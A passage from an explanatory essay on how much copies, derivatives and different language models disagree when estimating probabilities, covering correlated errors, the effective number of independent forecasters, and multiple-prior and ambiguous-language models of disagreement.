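The lowest and highest of many answers are not necessarily the limits of the system's range of probabilities. In an invented example, one model estimates the chance that a bridge will close next year twenty times, giving these answers in per cent: 33, 28, 34, 30, 35, 25, 33, 29, 36, 27, 31, 30, 22, 33, 29, 41, 30, 34, 28, 32.

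| Runs counted | Lowest | Highest | Gap | Average | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 28 | 35 | 7 | 32 | 1.3 |
| First 10 | 25 | 36 | 11 | 31 | 1.2 |
| All 20 | 22 | 41 | 19 | 31 | 0.9 |

As runs are added, the average forecast settles, but the gap between the lowest and highest tends to grow, because a new run can widen it but never narrow it. If forecasts follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations for five runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Adding runs would therefore give the designer more information but a vaguer system. With a standard deviation of 10.5 points, a hundred runs would span about half the scale, even though their average would have a standard error of only about one point.

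Runs with the same weights and context are draws from one distribution, so they should count as one view. The designer can average the runs of each distinct copy and then compare the averages. Suppose three distinct copies are run twenty times each, and their averages are 31%, 36% and 42%. The range is then 31% to 42%, even if the sixty separate answers range from 22% to 53%.

Even this range can widen but never narrow as the designer adds derivatives, and one odd derivative can widen it a lot. So it also helps to report the standard deviation of the averages, which doesn't grow merely because there are more of them.

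The designer should average the copies' stated probabilities rather than their yes-or-no votes. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked models for a yes or no ten times on each of 100 events and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability. GPT-5's squared error was 0.239 by this method, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and 0.165 when it stated a probability directly.

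### Models of one family

Yang and colleagues also measured how much models' forecasts differed when every model received the same news and prediction market prices. The GPT-5 variants were close together, but they were one model run at three levels of reasoning effort, so their agreement is weak evidence about derivatives. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, two models from Meta, were 0.43 apart on average, the second-largest gap between any two models.

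That number is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two forecasts' probabilities for each possible outcome. For scale, the market prices before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal were about 74% for a Madrid win, 15% for a draw and 14% for Al Hilal. GPT-4o gave 70%, 20% and 10%, a distance of about 0.08 from the market. In an event with two outcomes, a distance of 0.43 means the forecasts differ by about 30 percentage points. Maverick is a larger network than Scout, so neither can be a fine-tuned copy of the other, and a shared family name evidently guarantees little similarity.

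*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce agreement one third of the time, and the average pair agreed 60% of the time. A more closely related pair, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, which seem to share a language model, agreed 97% of the time.

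### Models of different developers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

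That conclusion is too strong, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Two people who ignored the questions and each other, and picked every probability at random between 0 and 1, would still have correlated errors. If half the events happened, the variance of the outcomes would be 1/4 and the variance of each person's picks would be 1/12, so the correlation of their errors would be (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. The contrast with human forecasters holds only if the human figures come from the same kind of question.

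The gap between two models' forecasts equals the gap between their errors, because the outcome cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. Spiro's correlations, squared errors and average errors therefore imply a typical (root mean square) gap of about 25 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and 29 points between Gemini and each of the others. The gaps would be wider if we excluded the 27% of questions on which all three models were correct and nearly certain, perhaps because they had seen the answers in training.

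All three models shared a bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 12, 7 and 14 points on average. Averaging the models would leave a bias of 11 points, which can't be detected from the gap between the models.

Newer models agreed far more closely about football. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models from several developers, whose probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging the seven models' probabilities reduced the squared error, summed over the three results, by only 0.0047. This reduction equals the summed variance among the models, so their standard deviation was about 4 percentage points for each result.

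Here are the measurements on one scale. A typical gap between two forecasts is about 1.4 times the standard deviation.

| What differed | What they estimated | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of GPT-5.4 with one prompt | Optimism from 0 to 100 | 2 |
| Runs of one model trained to forecast | Yes-or-no events | 7 |
| Runs of GPT-5.1 with web search | Yes-or-no events | 10.5 |
| Seven models from several developers | Football results | 4 |
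| Three models from different developers | Yes-or-no events on Metaculus | 17 to 21 |

Disagreement did not grow steadily from runs to families to developers. Runs of a single model on general questions varied more than seven different models did on football. The subject and the available information seem to affect disagreement at least as much as how closely the forecasters are related.

### What a hundred copies are worth

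A narrow range may tempt a designer to count the copies as a hundred witnesses. Suppose each of *n* forecasts has an error with variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. With *m* independent forecasts it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) does, gives the effective number of independent views:

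*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is the correlation between copies, n copies are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 100 copies, that is about 1.2 when ρ = 0.8 and about 4.8 when ρ = 0.2. The number can't exceed 1/ρ however many copies there are, so the limits are 1.25 and 5. Ten copies already give about 1.2 and 3.6, so the other ninety add little.

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39, so the nine models are worth 2.2 independent ones, and the limit as more models are added is 2.6. The corresponding figure for humans was 5.8. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of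 the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. Combining better models may therefore give fewer independent estimates.

The effective number doesn't measure shared beliefs alone, because ρ can include other things. By this formula, ten runs of the GPT-5.1 forecaster were equivalent to 1.07 independent forecasts (0.1517/0.1417). But part of the remaining error comes from chance events that no forecaster could have predicted. Even a perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses would have an error of 0.25, and copies of it would appear to share all their mistakes.

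*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem in measuring the correlation between repeated judgments by one model. An accurate model accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones in nearly every run, so pooling the two kinds of answer makes its judgments look highly correlated. Computing ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers avoids this problem.

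A group can also gain more than the limit of 1/ρ on its effective number suggests. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that agents built from one base model and prompt all give the same answer with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. Say ρ is 0.2 and each of 101 agents is right 60% of the time. When they answer independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so its overall accuracy is about 90% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 98%). The majority of five fully independent agents, roughly the effective number, would be right only 68% of the time. *The Phases of Hierarchy* concludes more generally that the gain depends on how the mistakes occur together, not only on the correlation between pairs.

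These agents vote without exchanging messages. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures ρ after agents have exchanged messages, because language models conform to one another, which correlates their answers. Letting copies confer before collecting their probabilities therefore lowers the effective number of copies, unless they have different facts to share.

### Reasons to expect a narrow range, and reasons to doubt it

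Instances share all their weights, and derivatives share a pretraining run, which removes much of the variation between random seeds even when copies diverge halfway through training. Rewording the question also changes little. Yang and colleagues tried a concise prompt, a long one and one rewritten by another model, and each model's squared error changed by about 0.01 at most. Averaging the probabilities across wordings didn't help substantially because they were already similar. If models from unrelated companies make the same mistakes, copies of one model should share even more of them.

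However, fine-tuning can change how a derivative weighs evidence, and there is still no direct comparison of derivatives on open questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues' 97% figure shows that related models can be very close, but it concerns multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two models can choose the same option while one gives it a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.9.

Role prompts are a weaker reason to expect a wide range, because in one study they produced little variety without facts about the individuals. Graham and colleagues compared the spread of simulated executives' ratings within each quarter with that of the real executives. The simulated spread was about 25% of the real one when the prompt contained none of the person's earlier answers, and 90% when it included them.

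Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, recommend comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, but their experiment covers only bare models. They estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' answers. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, agreement on wrong answers exceeded chance by 0.167 for the most similar pairs and by 0.086, about half as much, for the least similar.

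The best reason to expect a wide range is that many questions have little data behind them. Football teams play often, and bookmakers publish odds. A question about whether a new treaty will hold has no such record, so two models must rely on what they learned about loosely similar cases. The 4 points for football and the 17 to 21 for Metaculus fit this explanation, but the studies also differed in other ways. The football models were newer, and Spiro's models saw only each question's title and background.

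A reasonable guess is that instances with the same context leave no range once noise is averaged out. Derivatives of one base model probably leave a range of a few percentage points on questions with plenty of data. The range could be ten points or more on questions with little data, but this figure has the least evidence behind it.

### Agreement shows a shared starting point

Even if the range turns out to be narrow, the copies' agreement cannot show that the evidence supports one number.

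After seeing a single toss land heads, a thousand copies of a program with Ruth's prior all give a probability of 2/3, a thousand with Vera's all give 3/4, and a thousand with Omar's, which favours heads, all give 11/12. The range within each group is zero. Combining one program from each group gives a range from 2/3 to 11/12. The width of the range depends on which priors the designer included, and copying a program adds no new ones.

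Confident agreement among samples of one model is weak evidence of truth. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from models, in sets of 50 answers per question. On hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, gave consistent answers less often but was about as accurate. GPT and Claude models also shared some confident errors more often than chance would explain.

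Agreement between different models is better evidence, but it is still weaker than agreement between independent judges. In Kohli's test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 91% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.99% of the items they all agreed on.

To learn how firmly the evidence supports a probability, the designer has to vary the starting point. She can use other developers' models or other seeds, or state several base rates in the prompt and see how much the answers change. If prompts that start from 10% and from 40% both end near 70% after a model has read the documents, the documents largely determine the answer. If they end at 25% and 65%, the evidence leaves a wide range, even if a thousand copies agree on 45% when the prompt states no base rate. The test still relies on the model to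 weigh the documents properly, and varying the base rates will not reveal an error in that weighing.

Sampling noise and careless updating can also make copies disagree about a question that the evidence nearly settles, so the range of their probabilities can be wider or narrower than the range the evidence allows.

### When the shared prior is a set

Copies can share an imprecise prior. For example, a program might keep both Ruth's and Vera's priors and report "between 2/3 and 3/4" after one head. All its copies report the same range, so combining them adds no imprecision, but each copy is still imprecise. A designer who required a single number from each copy would not see that range.

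*Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) gives a formal model of games in which each player has a set of priors, which may differ between players. After receiving private information, a player applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set, may discard some of the results, and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff under the remaining posteriors.

These cautious agents won't bet with each other if their sets have even one distribution in common. As with an ordinary common prior, the expected gains under that distribution add up to zero, so at least one agent's worst case is no better than zero, and that agent declines. For example, one instance's credences in a claim might run from 0.3 to 0.5 and another's from 0.45 to 0.6. If a ticket pays a dollar when the claim is true, the first instance won't sell it for less than 50 cents, and the second won't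 pay more than 45. If the first instance's range stopped at 0.4, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and both would accept a price of 42 cents.

Private information complicates this, because the outcome depends on how agents update. Kajii and Ui's *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors* (2004) gives the exact condition under which there is no trade that everyone always commonly knows to be favourable. The condition is on the agents' sets of posteriors, and so indirectly on their rules for updating. To see why the rule matters, suppose Alice and Bob share a set of two priors, *P* and *Q*, and each privately sees a light that is red or blue.

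| Alice's light | Bob's light | Is the claim true? | *P* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| Red | Red | No | 1/4 | 0 |
| Red | Blue | Yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| Red | Blue | No | 0 | 1/4 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| Blue | Red | No | 1/4 | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | Yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 0 | 1/4 |

Both priors give the claim a probability of 1/2, so there is no range at the start. If Alice sees red, *P* gives the claim 2/3 and *Q* gives it 0. If she sees blue, these values swap. Either way, her range runs from 0 to 2/3. By the same calculation, Bob's range runs from 1/3 to 1. Their ranges overlap, and neither will bet with the other.

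Suppose each of them now keeps only the prior that made their own light more likely. Red has probability 3/4 under *P* and 1/4 under *Q*, so Alice keeps *P* after red and *Q* after blue, and always says 2/3. Bob follows the same rule and always says 1/3. Both numbers are common knowledge, and Alice is willing to buy Bob's ticket for 50 cents. They share a set of priors and a rule, but they agree to disagree because the rule made them discard different parts of the set.

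The example also shows that copies can share a starting credence without sharing a prior. If the designer had asked only for the probability of the claim before the lights came on, every copy would have said 1/2, whichever of the two priors it held.

Comparing ranges one claim at a time can also miss a difference between sets of priors. *Agreeable Bets with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) distinguishes bets, which depend on whether one event happens, from trades, which can specify a different payment in every state. If each person has a single prior, two people who can find a trade that favours both can also find a bet that does. Kajii and Ui show that this is not always true when each person has a set of priors, though it is true for one well-behaved class of sets.

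Suppose one of three firms will win a contract. Ned gives each a probability of 1/3. Oda's set of distributions consists of (0, 0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and all mixtures of the two. Her ranges for the three firms are 0 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4. Each range contains Ned's 1/3, so they can't agree on a bet about any one firm. But no distribution in her set gives all three firms 1/3. Suppose Ned pays Oda $45 if the second firm wins, and she pays him $5 if the first wins and $55 if the third does. Oda expects to gain $5 under every distribution in her set, and Ned also expects to gain $5. A designer who checked only that two copies' ranges overlap on each question would miss bets like this one.

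### One question, two readings

Economists often call beliefs held as a set of priors "ambiguous". Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, use the word in its everyday sense, for statements that people can interpret in different ways. Their simplest model has one state, in which one player reads a statement as true and the other as false. The players have a common prior, and each knows how the other reads the statement. It is common knowledge that one player gives the statement probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0.

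Copies could easily interpret the same statement differently. One derivative may count a bridge as closed when the council bars only lorries, and another may not. Halpern and Kets prove a limit on the resulting disagreement. If the shared prior assigns a probability of at most ε to the states in which the interpretations differ, the players' commonly known probabilities can't differ by more than ε. So if the shared prior gives a 4% chance to a ban on lorries alone, the two derivatives' commonly known probabilities that the bridge will close can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

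Halpern and Kets also examine Aumann's remark about people "fed precisely the same information". Suppose a report goes to both of two instances, only to the first, or only to the second, with equal probability, and both in fact receive it. Each is certain that it has the report but assigns a probability of 1/2 to the other having it. They share a prior and have read the same words, yet they assign different probabilities to the first instance having the report. Agreement follows if everyone interprets the message in the same way and commonly believes that all received it.

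A designer can do much to meet both conditions by telling every copy which documents the others have and by writing down what would count as a "yes". Any model in which agents share a prior but read statements differently can be converted into an equivalent one in which they read statements alike but have different priors. Halpern and Kets show that the converse is false, because some differences in priors cannot be explained as differences in reading. Any gap that remains after the wording is made precise and the documents are pooled must therefore come from the priors, the updating or noise.
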